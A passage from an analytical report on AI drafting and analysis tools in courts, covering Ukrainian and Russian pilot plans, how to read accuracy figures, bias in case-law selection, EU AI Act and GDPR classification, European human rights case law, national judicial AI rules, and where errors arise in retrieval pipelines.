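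In a speech that Bernaziuk summarises, Colin Birss, Chancellor of the High Court of England and Wales, described running a secure version of Copilot on his finished draft judgments to find contradictions and improve the wording. This kind of output, a review of the judge's own text, is not among the five in the first section. Its clear advantage is that the judge has already read the file and reached a view, and can check a reported contradiction by looking at two paragraphs. But it saves little of the time judges spend reading and deciding.

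A review can also push judges, depending on the standard it applies. Russian courts are testing tools that check rulings against the Supreme Court's positions, and the second stage of the pilots extends to 21 regions, according to *Верховный суд утвердил концепцию внедрения ИИ в судопроизводство* (Murza, 2026) in the newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. Ukraine's concept for its court system also includes software that detects departures from case law. A judge who departs from earlier rulings for a good reason would get the same warning as one who overlooked them.

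Russia also has the most ambitious plan for drafts. Its Supreme Court approved a concept under which, by 2030, AI should prepare 30–50% of draft procedural documents and judges should approve at least 80% of these drafts without substantial changes (*Через три года готовить судебные акты в российских судах будет ИИ*, CNews, 2026). At least 24–40% of all such documents would then consist largely of machine text that a judge left unchanged. Many of them may be routine orders, and the tool is supposed to supply the structure and individual passages, with links to sources that the judge must check.

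The 80% target is still a bad idea. If the drafts are good, judges will approve most of them without a target. If 40% of the drafts have serious faults, a court can reach 80% only when judges leave faults uncorrected. The concern about "groundless" rejections in Ukraine's ministry draft has the same weakness, because it treats a judge's agreement as a sign that the tool works. Sergei Pashin, a retired federal judge in Russia, expects judges to spend more time checking for invented legal acts than the drafts save.

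Estonia also plans AI-written drafts of judgments. Argentina's Prometea, developed in the public prosecutor's office of Buenos Aires, drafts legal opinions after comparing a new case with earlier ones. The court still has to decide whether to follow the prosecutor's opinion, though Prometea often appears in debates about robot judges. The figures usually quoted for its speed and accuracy are its developers' claims.

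| System | What goes in | What comes out | What the judge must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Ninth Circuit's text recognition | Handwritten filings | Readable text | Read the filing as before | In use |
| Copilot, as Birss uses it | The judge's finished draft | Contradictions and suggested wording | Decide what to change | In use |
| Ukraine's July draft | Case file, time limits and case law | Note without a conclusion | Check the note against the file, then decide | Pilot set for October 2026, start unconfirmed |
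| Ukraine's ministry draft | Case file, earlier rulings and police records | Full draft ruling and a "likely outcome" | Sign, or reject with a reason, within five days | Proposed, no fixed start |
| Russia's court services | Case materials, laws and case law | Parts of draft procedural documents | Check and approve | Pilot planned for early 2027 |

### How to read a recommendation's accuracy

A recommended outcome gives the judge more than a note but less than a full draft. The Consultative Council of European Judges, an advisory body of the Council of Europe, does not reject such recommendations altogether. According to Bernaziuk's summary, its 2023 opinion on assistive technology lists predicting an outcome as a possible use, to help judges test their own conclusions. This use assumes that the judge has already reached a conclusion.

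Before a court accepts any recommendation, it will want to know how often the tool is right, but the usual figures are easy to misread. One tool that makes recommendations on legal aid has a reported balanced accuracy of 81.3%. For a yes-or-no question, balanced accuracy is the average of the tool's accuracy on cases that deserve a yes and its accuracy on cases that deserve a no.

Balanced accuracy is useful because a tool can score high on ordinary accuracy by always recommending the more common outcome. For example, if a court should grant 900 of 1,000 legal aid applications and refuse 100, a program that recommends "grant" every time, without examining any application, has an ordinary accuracy of 90%. But it gets 100% of the grants and 0% of the refusals right, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 50%, the same as tossing a coin would give on average.

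A score of 81.3% is clearly better than that, but it can describe very different tools. One tool might get 90% of the grants and 72.6% of the refusals right. It would recommend refusal wrongly for 90 people and rightly for about 73, so more than half of its recommended refusals would be mistakes. If the two shares were reversed, the balanced accuracy would still be 81.3%, but the tool would recommend refusing legal aid to about 247 people who should get it. A judge needs to know both shares and how common each outcome is in her court.

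She also needs to know what the developers counted as a correct answer. Developers often compare the tool with past decisions because nothing else is available in large numbers. If they did so here, a high score means that the tool agrees with earlier judges. If earlier judges in a field were too strict, a tool could score high by being too strict as well.

### Whether a note without a conclusion is neutral

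The limits in the July draft rest on the idea that a text with no conclusion leaves the decision open. This is nearly true of a list of documents but much less true of a description of the case, because whoever describes a case has to choose what to mention, what to put first and which judgments to cite.

Both of these notes on the housing case are accurate, and neither contains a conclusion.

| Part of the note | Note A | Note B |
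|---|---|---|
| Facts | The deadline was 14 March. The authority stamped the application on 16 March. | The applicant was in hospital from 10 to 15 March (page 31). The authority received her application on 16 March. |
| Missing items | The file has no request for more time. | The file has no sign that the authority asked about the delay. |
| Case law | Three judgments in which courts dismissed claims after late applications | Three judgments in which courts excused short delays caused by illness |

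Note A points towards dismissal and Note B towards helping the applicant, yet both would satisfy a rule that bans conclusions, predictions and operative parts. Both would also pass a check for false statements.

The choice of case law can be one-sided even if nobody intends it. About 85% of Ukraine's offence cases end directly in a penalty, so a note citing five earlier rulings picked at random would contain only rulings that impose one about 44% of the time (0.85 to the fifth power). A real search instead selects texts that resemble the file, and if most of the file comes from the police, the closest matches may well be rulings that repeat police reports.

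There is no obvious correction. The tool could cite as many rulings for the driver as against, but if drivers lose 95 out of 100 such cases, citing three rulings on each side makes a settled question look open. The tool could instead give the judge that proportion. This would represent the case law accurately, but it comes very close to the prediction that paragraph 14 forbids. Russia's concept accepts this kind of figure, because it allows an estimate of the likely outcome for a category of cases and rules out a prediction for the individual case. A judge deciding a single case will not find it easy to maintain that distinction.

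Omission may be the more serious problem in the July draft, and one cause is timing. The draft allows the software to prepare the note once the court has registered the police file. The accused person can send explanations and evidence afterwards, which the court adds to the case materials, but the draft does not require the tool to update the note. A driver's account that arrives a week later could therefore be missing from the document the judge reads first, even though no one decided to leave it out. One added sentence could fix this by requiring a new note whenever someone adds a document, or at least a visible warning that the note is older than part of the file.

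The note can also help the accused, because it may warn of missing details and inconsistent times, and in an offence case most such defects are in police paperwork. A tired judge might overlook an unsigned page that the software finds every time. It would take a trial of the notes to find out whether the warnings outweigh the one-sided case law, and nobody has yet run one.

Ukraine's judges draw the line elsewhere. The official commentary on the Code of Judicial Ethics, again in Bernaziuk's summary, permits AI to build a chronology from documents but forbids it to rank evidence by importance. The line is hard to place because a chronology of a 40-page file must leave things out. Including the hospital stay but omitting a telephone call to the authority requires a judgement about importance.

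Better design can fix some of these problems. A court could require every note to follow the same order, quote the person's explanation word for word, give the page for each fact and list the pages it did not use. With such a list, the judge in the housing case could see that Note A contains nothing from page 31 and turn to that page. These rules would help judges see what the tool selected and left out, but the tool would still decide what to include.

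### The comparison with law clerks

Defenders of analytical notes reply that judges have always worked from other people's selections. In many courts, a clerk or assistant reads the file first, writes a memorandum and picks the case law. A clerk may be careless, dislike a certain type of claimant or leave out a relevant page. People still regard the judge as deciding the case, because she can open the file and is responsible for the ruling.

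The reply is right that if no one but the judge may influence what she notices, courts can't have clerks either. In some respects, a tool is also easier to control than a person. A court can give it the same file twice, once with the hospital letter and once without, and compare the notes it produces. It can repeat this test with a thousand files in a weekend. A clerk would not accept that much testing, and one who knew about the test would work more carefully than usual.

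The comparison between the tool and a clerk also fails in other ways. A judge can ask her clerk why his note omits the hospital stay, and he may say that he thought it irrelevant or admit that he skipped the page. If she asks a language model, it generates a plausible explanation by the same process it used to write the note, and that explanation need not match what caused the omission. She also learns over months that one clerk is weak on deadlines and another is harsh on tenants. But a supplier can update a model overnight, and what she learned about the old version may mislead her about the new one.

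Scale makes a larger difference. If every local court used the same tool, a person who lost in one court would face the same selection of precedents in the next. Even an appeal might not help if the higher court used it too.

A clerk works for the court, but it is less clear whom an AI assistant serves, because private companies build many of the models and, in Ukraine, a government ministry has been shaping the project. At the round table in March, Yehor Krasnov, a Supreme Court judge in commercial cases, objected that "we cannot fully regulate what we do not develop and do not control", as the Ukrainian Judiciary reported. He mentioned American courts that run closed local models trained only on the relevant case law. A closed model addresses the concern about where the data go, but someone still has to choose the judgments it is trained on.

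This point matters especially in administrative cases, because the state is always on one side. If a part of the government sets the template, the resident has the same reason to object as the housing authority would have if the resident's lawyer chose the clerk who summarised the file. The July draft keeps the rules for the courts' own system within regulations approved under the law, and it says technical requirements may not change anyone's procedural rights. But the number of judgments a note cites, and whether the police report or the driver's explanation comes first, could easily be treated as purely technical settings.

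The comparison with clerks would also justify more than its defenders usually want. Clerks in many courts write full drafts of judgments, and judges sign them. If a tool may write notes because clerks do, it may write rulings for the same reason, and the July draft's limits would make no sense. Ukraine's Supreme Court evidently sees a difference, since it bars its staff from generating draft rulings automatically but lets them use AI to summarise case law. A better, more modest argument for notes is that when one is wrong or one-sided, the judge still has to write the ruling herself, which gives her a chance to notice that something is missing.

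## Where the law separates advice from decision

A clerk can draft a whole judgment without becoming the judge. Legislators, courts and judicial councils have set different limits on how much of that work a machine may do. The notes in Ukraine's July draft contain no conclusion, but in the European Union a tool that wrote them would probably count as a high-risk system. Brazil's judicial council classes AI text that helps a judge write a ruling as low-risk, provided the judge directs it.

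### High-risk tools under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 permits high-risk AI systems but requires testing, documentation and human oversight. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 8(a), which SpringLex (2024) reproduces from the EU's Official Journal, covers systems meant to help a court, or someone acting for it, with "researching and interpreting facts and the law" or with applying the law to the facts of a case. Recital 61, in the Act's explanatory preamble, bases this classification on the risk of bias, error and opacity. Under the same recital, AI may support a judge's power to decide but should not replace it.

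Point 8(a) does not mention recommendations. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a tool can assist a judge in applying the law without recommending a decision. Under the draft, point 8(a) covers a tool that helps with either interpreting or applying the law. But the Act joins the two activities with "and", so a supplier may argue in court that a system has to do both.

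A tool that summarises case law can be high-risk in this way. Suppose it receives the resident's file, finds twelve judgments on late applications and writes: "Courts excuse short delays caused by illness if the applicant filed promptly afterwards." The tool chose those judgments because of what was in the file, and drew from them a rule that perhaps none of them states in those words, even though it did not tell the judge what to do. Under the draft guidelines, mere retrieval is an auxiliary service, but a tool that resolves an ambiguity or draws a legal conclusion from what it retrieved is helping to interpret the law. A judge who relies on the tool's sentence takes her legal rule from it and has only the dates left to check.

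A public database that summarises each published judgment in the same words for every reader is exempt, because nobody wrote those summaries with the resident's case in mind.

The line between search and interpretation is less clear in the software. If the judge types "late application, illness", the tool is a search engine and falls outside the high-risk class. If she uploads all 40 pages and the tool suggests judgments that fit the facts, it is probably high-risk, although the program may be making the same comparison with a longer query. The distinction still makes some sense, because a judge who types a search must first notice the illness herself, whereas a tool that is given all the pages identifies what the case is about for her.

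### The exemptions, and why an analytical note may not qualify

Article 6(3) of the Act lets a supplier take a listed system out of the high-risk class if the system does one of four limited things:

- a narrow procedural task, such as turning scans into text or flagging an incomplete form;
- improving something that a person has already finished;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
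- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing documents.

The supplier itself assesses whether an exemption applies, though the European Commission wants it to read the exemptions narrowly. No exemption applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things like a person's reliability or likely behaviour. A tool that only counts a driver's earlier convictions probably does not profile him, but one that estimates whether he will drive drunk again does.

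Most parts of an analytical note, taken individually, appear to fall outside the high-risk class. A chronology of the events documented in the file is not covered by point 8(a), spotting a missing signature is a procedural task, and a general list of the statutes on housing allowances is preparatory. Selecting precedents to match the file is high-risk, however, and because the draft guidelines assess a combined system as a whole, this one component can bring the rest of the note into the class. A court could avoid this by leaving out the case law, but it would lose one of the few parts of the note that save the judge time.

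Deadlines are also hard to classify. The draft guidelines accept technical checks, but they treat help with even a single element of a legal assessment as help in applying the law. Checking whether a claim reached the court in time is usually technical, but in the housing case the whole dispute is whether the application reached the authority in time, so calling it "two days late" in a note arguably applies the law to the facts. Older software that subtracts one date from another might not be covered by the Act, because its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people.

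The exemptions are broadest for tools that work on text the judge has already written. Birss's use of Copilot to polish his finished drafts would be exempt as long as the changes did not alter the substance. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a web page of examples, goes further and exempts a tool that compares the judge's draft with the file and points out facts the draft does not address. In the housing case, such a tool could point out that the judge's draft does not address page 31, but it would lose the exemption if its output added that the hospital stay excuses the delay.

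Applied to the five outputs, the draft guidelines lead to roughly these results.

| Output | Probable class | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | Not high-risk if the judge searches by keyword or area of law | The tool picks judgments by analysing the facts of the case |
| Summary | Exempt for published judgments in a general database, probably high-risk for a summary that identifies the legal issues in a file | Limiting the tool to extracting names, dates and other fixed details |
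| Analytical note | Probably high-risk if it selects case law for the file | Limiting it to a document list, a chronology and general references to statutes |
| Recommended outcome | High-risk | Removing the recommendation, and perhaps more |
| Draft decision | High-risk, even for small claims | Using the tool only to edit a text the judge has written |

A supplier cannot change these classifications just by requiring a judge to approve every draft. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the task is narrow or preparatory.

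The classification depends on what the supplier intends the system to do. A summariser built for courts must meet the high-risk requirements before anyone uses it, but a general office assistant does not become high-risk just because one judge pastes in a file and asks for a ruling. Under Article 25 of the Act, a court that gives such an assistant a new, high-risk purpose can take on the supplier's duties. That rule is much harder to apply to a judge who uses the assistant this way without telling the court.

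All of this could still change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the general part of the same package, state that they are not binding and that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the package on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says there was no formal timetable for a final version.

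### What human oversight means in Article 14

Article 14 of the Act is addressed mainly to suppliers, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The person overseeing it must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help her stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, the court that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

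A judge has more authority than almost any other user of AI, so she easily meets that requirement for human oversight. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires her to open the file. A supplier could meet much of Article 14 by linking every sentence of a draft to a page, displaying a warning about automation bias and adding a large "reject" button. A judge with sixty drafts a day could still sign all of them without opening the files. The best argument against such an arrangement is probably that Article 26 requires support for the person overseeing the system, and a court that allows four minutes per file hardly provides it. No court can have tested that reading, because the duty does not apply yet.

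A judge's power to override also depends on the kind of output. She can reject a draft or ignore a recommended outcome because she can see both, but if a summary leaves out the hospital stay, she sees nothing to override. Keyword search is outside the high-risk class, so it carries no Article 14 duty, even though a search can miss the one judgment that would have helped the resident.

The EU has postponed these duties through an amending law, which lawyers call the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Systems listed in Annex III now have to comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting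 up national authorities. Systems already on the market also have a grace period, and the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring theirs into line. A court that starts using a drafting tool in 2026 may therefore work with it for years before Article 14 applies. Until then, the limits have to come from data protection law, the right to a fair trial and the judges' own rules.

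Ukraine is not an EU member, so the Act does not bind its courts. But as a candidate for membership, it will have to bring its law into line before it joins.

### Whether a draft can itself be the decision

Data protection law gives rights to the person whose file the tool processes. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A ruling on a housing allowance has legal effects, but at first sight the article does not cover it if a judge signs it, because a person was involved.

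European data protection authorities stated in their 2018 guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how the agency had arrived at her score, it explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it merely supplied information while its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application when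 the score was low. The Court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency could deny having decided anything.

SCHUFA's credit score came with no recommendation to refuse the loan, so a court cannot assume that Article 22 is irrelevant just because its tool makes no recommendation. With search results, summaries and most notes, the judge still has so much to do that calling the ruling automated would be strange. But a note containing the fact that settles the case, such as the two days in the housing file, is closer to a credit score.

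The harder case is a judge who receives a recommended outcome or a full draft and signs nearly every time. If SCHUFA applies to her, the draft counts as the decision despite her signature. Clément's warning about the official who signs a list prepared by a machine would then describe her too. There are several reasons to doubt that the judgment reaches this far.

The gap that worried the Court hardly exists when a judge decides a case. SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, and the woman could not get an explanation from either. A court issues one ruling with reasons, and the person can usually appeal. This seems the best argument for not applying the SCHUFA rule to judges, although it is weaker if a ministry or a private supplier runs the model and the court cannot explain how the model produced a draft.

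A high signing rate also does not by itself show that a judge relies on the tool. Suppose a tool writes 1,000 drafts and 50 of them are wrong. A careful judge who finds every error signs 950 (95%), a judge who misses half of the errors signs 975 (97.5%), and one who reads nothing signs all 1,000 (100%). All three rates count as "nearly every draft", yet the first judge did not rely on the tool at all. Showing that a judge draws strongly on a draft requires knowing what she would have decided without it.

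The outcome in SCHUFA depended on what lenders actually did with the score, so a judge's legal duty to examine the case for herself should not count for much in defence of drafting tools. Loan officers have no such duty, but its existence does not show that judges have time to perform it.

Article 22 allows automated decisions if a national law authorises them and protects the person's rights and interests, so a legislature that loses this argument could respond with a statute. Offence cases may fall under a separate EU directive on police and criminal justice data, which has a similar rule in its Article 11. Data protection authorities cannot supervise courts when they act as courts, so a driver would probably have to raise the point on appeal.

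The SCHUFA reasoning fits a court where judges have no real opportunity to examine the drafts, but not a judge who reads the 40 pages and agrees with the draft. A court cannot distinguish these situations from the signing rate alone. Ukraine's courts are outside the GDPR, but Ukrainian data protection law gives people a right to protection from automated decisions that have legal consequences for them.

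### The right to a tribunal

The European Convention on Human Rights binds Ukraine and every EU state. Article 6 entitles people to an independent and impartial tribunal. It does not mention machines, but the European Court of Human Rights has dealt with cases in which judges handed over part of their work to other people.

In *Beaumartin v. France* (1994), France's highest administrative court had asked the foreign minister how to interpret a treaty and then treated the answer as binding. The European Court found that deferring in this way was a violation, because a tribunal must have full jurisdiction and be independent of the executive and the parties. By analogy, a judge may read a recommended outcome, but a system that makes it hard to depart from one is open to the same objection, especially if the government runs it. The Ukrainian ministry's first plan, which included a council to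 discourage "groundless" rejections, has this problem.

Courts also have to give reasons. They don't have to answer every argument, but they must address any that could decide the case. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a tenant facing eviction from his bar argued that the owner had sued too late. The appeal court ordered the eviction without addressing this argument, and the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 6. The housing case is similar. If the resident argues that her illness excuses the delay, a decision that dismisses her claim without mentioning the illness probably breaches Article 6, whether a judge or an AI drafted it.

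The duty to give reasons, however, is a weak test of whether the judge thought about the case at all. It applies to the text of the ruling, and a language model can produce a fluent paragraph on the hospital stay in seconds. A correct paragraph meets the requirement even if the judge never read it. Before such tools existed, somebody at least had to think about an argument to answer it.

In *Öztürk v. Germany*, the European Court of Human Rights extended the guarantees of a criminal trial to a careless-driving fine of only 60 German marks, because the rule applied to all road users and the fine was meant to punish and deter. But the Court also accepted that states may let administrative authorities punish minor offences, as long as the person can then take the case to a proper tribunal.

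That second part allows some automation, but not where Ukraine plans to use it. When an authority uses software to issue a parking fine, the court that hears the driver's challenge provides the protection. In Ukrainian drink-driving cases, a judge imposes the original penalty. If she merely signs a draft, no tribunal examines the case unless the driver appeals, and many never do.

Other cases concern who presents the accusation. In *Karelin v. Russia* (2016), no prosecutor took part in an offence case, so the judge in effect had to argue the charge as well as rule on it. The European Court found that this undermined impartiality, and found the same fault in Ukraine in *Mikhaylova v. Ukraine* (2018). An analytical note can make this problem worse even if it contains no conclusion. For example, a note might list a missing police signature on the breath-test record. This helps the driver if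 the judge treats the defect as a weakness in the evidence, but if she sends the file back for the police to correct, the court's software has helped to prepare the prosecution's case.

### Ukraine's constitution and the judges' ethics code

Article 124 of Ukraine's constitution reserves justice to the courts and bars the delegation of judicial functions or their appropriation by other bodies or officials. People write the software that drafts AI rulings and set its parameters, and if a ministry does so, a body outside the courts is shaping the verdicts. A supporter of AI-written rulings who replies that software is neither a body nor an official is therefore reading the article too literally. The supporter could argue more strongly that the judge has delegated nothing because her signature makes the ruling valid, since judges also sign what their clerks draft.

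A judge who can rewrite a draft verdict, order new evidence or start again still performs the whole judicial function. Under the ministry's first plan, she could only sign the draft or send the case back to the ordinary procedure, which gave her only a veto over a verdict she had not written. Search results, summaries and notes raise this problem less, because she still has to write the verdict herself.

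The legal form of the Ukrainian plans is a separate weakness. Under Article 92 of the constitution, only a law passed by parliament can regulate court proceedings and liability for administrative offences. A government resolution therefore cannot easily create a new procedure in which a driver waives objections and a judge has five days to sign. The July draft is safer here because it leaves the ordinary procedure unchanged.

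The Code of Judicial Ethics is stricter than the constitution, although it governs the conduct of judges and not the design of software. It requires that AI stay out of the assessment of evidence and the decision-making process. A search for judgments easily meets this condition, but a recommended outcome or a draft ruling seems to fail it, because it is hard to see how a proposed verdict could stay out of the decision. If the government introduced such drafts, judges would have to choose between using the official tool and following their own code. The official commentary permits chronologies, and the EU's draft guidelines also treat a timeline of the evidence as harmless.

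### Rules that judges have made for themselves

Judicial councils and senior judges have issued rules on AI faster than legislators have. Nearly all of these rules make the judge responsible for the ruling and forbid replacing her with AI, but they differ in what they expect her to do.

The most concrete instruction comes from England and Wales, where the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) states, "Judges must always read the underlying documents." It makes no exception for simple cases or good summaries. In the housing case, the judge would have to read the resident's 40 pages whichever of the five outputs she received. She could use a summary to navigate the file or refresh her memory, but not to avoid reading it.

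The same guidance lists summarising as a potentially useful task, provided the judge checks the result, and advises against using AI for legal research or legal analysis. The EU's draft guidelines almost reverse this ranking, since they treat search lightly and a summary of the legal issues in a case as probably high-risk. The British guidance is largely about public chatbots and whether a judge can verify their output. A judge can check a summary against the original document, but has nothing comparable for checking a chatbot's account of an unfamiliar area of law. The EU classification depends on how close the tool comes to the judge's reasoning. A court needs both tests, because output that is easy to verify can still influence the decision, and a tool with little role in the reasoning may still cite a judgment that doesn't exist.

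On 9 October 2026 the British judges added a policy on which AI tools the courts should adopt. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes their approach as "cautious but positive". Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes the central limit, that tools must not "determine the outcome of a case" or displace the judge's reasoning, analysis or discretion. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work. A steering group will be the only body that oversees new tools and pilots.

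This does not expressly ban recommended outcomes. On paper, a recommendation that the judge is free to reject does not determine anything. Whether it displaces her reasoning depends on whether she had begun to reason before she read it. In 2023, Birss, the judge who issued the statement, used ChatGPT for a passage of a judgment. He said he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable text. A judge who gets a draft before opening the file does not yet have an answer to check it against.

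Spain's General Council of the Judiciary, which governs the country's judges, permits AI only as support under "real, conscious, and effective human control", according to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT*. The council issued this rule, Instruction 2/2026, on 28 January 2026, and the official gazette published it two days later, according to *Ethics, Law and perception of Justice in the European digital environment* (2026), an article on judges' use of AI. On a strict reading, a judge lacks real control if she has no time to change a draft, conscious control if she does not know that her assistant used AI, and effective control if she reads every draft but misses the errors. The instruction also forbids AI systems to decide cases, evaluate facts or evidence, or interpret and apply the law on their own. Because the ban as reported is limited to systems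 acting on their own, it does not plainly cover a draft that a judge has asked for and then reviewed.

Portugal's judicial council is more explicit. Its rules allow AI for legal research, organising case information and non-binding drafts, according to ECO's *Juízes obrigados a revelar o uso de Inteligência Artificial nas decisões judiciais* (2026). The judge must review all generated content in full and may not leave the assessment of evidence or the interpretation of the law to the tool. That prohibition is difficult to apply when the tool drafts reasons, because a draft of the reasons in the housing case has to include some position on whether illness excuses the delay. Presumably the judge complies if she decides that point herself and the tool only puts her decision into words, but the rule would be clearer if it specified whether she must decide before the tool writes the draft.

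Brazil's National Council of Justice addresses this order in Resolution 615 of 2025. The resolution classes supporting texts for judicial acts as low-risk if the judge supervises the work, produces the final version and gives the instructions on which the text is based, above all on the merits. A system that itself reaches conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts is high-risk. The same four pages dismissing the resident's claim would therefore be low-risk if the judge told the tool to dismiss the claim and why, but high-risk if the tool reached that result. Under the EU's draft guidelines both would probably be high-risk, because they class a system by what it can produce. Brazil's approach fits the judge's role better, but it is easier to evade, since an instruction like "write the ruling" leaves the merits to the tool.

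In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court also considered whether a judge had decided a case before consulting AI. The judge had asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child had to pay fees for therapy, and had included the answers in his ruling. The Court found no breach of due process, because he had reached and reasoned his decision first. It accepted AI for administrative work and for correcting or condensing texts, but not for interpreting facts or resolving cases. A test based on the order of events is weak because the ruling looks the same either way, and usually only the judge knows when the decision was made.

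Morocco has one of the most restrictive rules. Its judicial council issued a circular on 30 November 2026 that limits commercial AI tools to preparatory, technical and research tasks, such as searching, summarising and translating, according to iAfrica's *Morocco's Judiciary Issues AI Rules*. Judges must check every law and precedent against official sources. The examples of permitted tasks do not include writing drafts or recommending outcomes. The restriction applies until the judiciary has its own system.

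The Council of Europe's bodies offer non-binding advice. CEPEJ's 2018 ethical charter includes a principle of user control, under which judges should be able to review the decisions and data behind a result and should not be bound by it. In December 2025, CEPEJ adopted more recent advice in its *Guidelines on the use of generative artificial intelligence for courts*.

The Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE) was due to go further in *Opinion No. 29*, devoted to AI in judicial decision-making. The CCJE's *Compilation of responses to the questionnaire* (2026) gathers the national replies. The CCJE first scheduled the opinion for adoption on 4–6 November 2026, then moved the date to 23–25 November. No adopted text had appeared by 4 December, so it is not yet clear whether the CCJE still accepts predicted outcomes as a way for judges to test their own conclusions, as it did in 2023.

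Some of the personal duties in these instruments are easier for an outsider to verify than others. An inspector can find out whether a judge opened a file or looked up a precedent, but "responsibility" and "control" are much harder to observe.

| Instrument | Force | What the judge must do personally |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding in the EU, for Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 | Oversee the tool, if the court assigns this to her, with the ability to understand, disregard and stop it |
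| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding in the EU, reach to judges' use of drafts unsettled | Review the case with real power to change the result, unless a law authorises an automated decision |
| European Convention, Article 6 | Binding in all member states of the Council of Europe, including Ukraine | Decide independently and answer the arguments that could change the outcome |
| Ukraine's constitution, Article 124 | Binding | Exercise the judicial function without delegating it |
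| Ukraine's Code of Judicial Ethics | Professional rule for judges | Assess the evidence and reach the decision without AI |
| England and Wales, guidance of 2025 and statement of 2026 | Judicial guidance and policy | Read the underlying documents, then review, verify and approve every output she uses |
| Spain, Instruction 2/2026 | Instruction of the judicial council | Keep real, conscious and effective control |
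| Portugal, rules of 2026 | Recommendations of the judicial council | Review all generated text in full, assess the evidence and interpret the law |
| Brazil, Resolution 615 of 2025 | Binding on the courts that the council oversees | Give the instructions on the merits and produce the final version |
| Colombia, judgment T-323 of 2024 | Constitutional case law | Interpret the facts, resolve the case and verify what the tool produced |
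| Morocco, circular of 2026 | Circular of the judicial council | Form her own view and check every law and precedent against official sources |

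## Checking the tool's account of the law and the case file

Several of these rules require the judge to verify what a tool produces. To do this in the time a simple case allows, the judge has to know where errors are likely. Where they are likely depends on how the tool turns scanned case files and a legal database into a page of text.

### From a scanned page to a cited judgment

Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) describe one such system in unusual detail in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*. They built it to test whether AI could support Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides public procurement disputes. The system's settings help explain how errors arise.

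The tool first converts the image of each page into text. A faint 16 can become a 10, and a stamp across a handwritten line can make both unreadable. The judge can catch a misread date only by looking at the image, which takes seconds if the note links each date to its page. An impossible sequence of dates, such as an authority's stamp dated before the applicant's signature, is a useful warning.

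The Polish system then split judgments and commentaries into pieces of at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words), which is a paragraph or two, so a rule can end up in one piece and its exception in the next. The system also discarded pieces of fewer than 100 characters, because most of them are headers or fragments. But "The date of posting counts as the date of filing" has fewer than 50 characters. If that sentence were left over as the last piece of a document, no search would find it. The excerpt in the note would still look normal, so the judge has to open the whole article.

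The next step is retrieval, where the typical error is returning a repealed version of the law. The old and new versions of an article may be identical except for a change from "14 days" to "30 days", so both match the question almost equally well. The judge should check which version was in force on the relevant date. In the housing case, that is normally the day of the application, not the day of the ruling.

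After that, the program ranks the results and passes the best few to the language model. The Polish system fetched five times as many results as it needed, then kept only the closest piece from each document. This avoids repetition, but if a judgment states the general rule on one page and the exception on another, the results will contain only one of them. The program also leaves out a contrary judgment ranked eleventh if it passes on only ten. The note doesn't show these omissions, so the judge has to run her own search, using words that favour the other side, such as "late application accepted".

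The model's summary can misdescribe a real judgment. For instance, if the retrieved passage sets out an argument that the court went on to reject, the summary may present that argument as the court's view. CEPEJ's advisory board on AI wrote in *Reflections of the AIAB on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that general-purpose models can supply information that is fairly well sourced but "generally not correctly interpreted". Confirming that the judgment exists won't reveal such an error, so the judge must read the cited paragraph and see how the case ended.

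The last step is to attach the citations. If the model writes the case number itself, the number may not match any judgment, so it is safer to have ordinary software copy it from the database. A fabricated citation is the easiest of these errors to catch, because looking it up in an official register takes about a minute.

A tool's instructions can also cause errors. Karp and colleagues told the models that they had to fill in the date from which a deadline runs. If the facts did not mention a formal requirement, the system treated it as met. Both choices made sense for an exam, where the description of the facts is complete. In a court, they would hide gaps that the judge needs to know about. A court should check that a tool can answer "not found" before adopting it.

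### The rule that the summary left out

Suppose the summary in the housing case reads: "The deadline expired on 14 March. The authority received the application on 16 March. The application was therefore two days late." But the statute treats an application as filed on the day the applicant posts it. Page 12 of the file is a scan of the envelope, which the resident's sister posted while the resident was in hospital. It is postmarked 13 March. The application was on time, so the judge does not need to decide whether illness excuses a delay.

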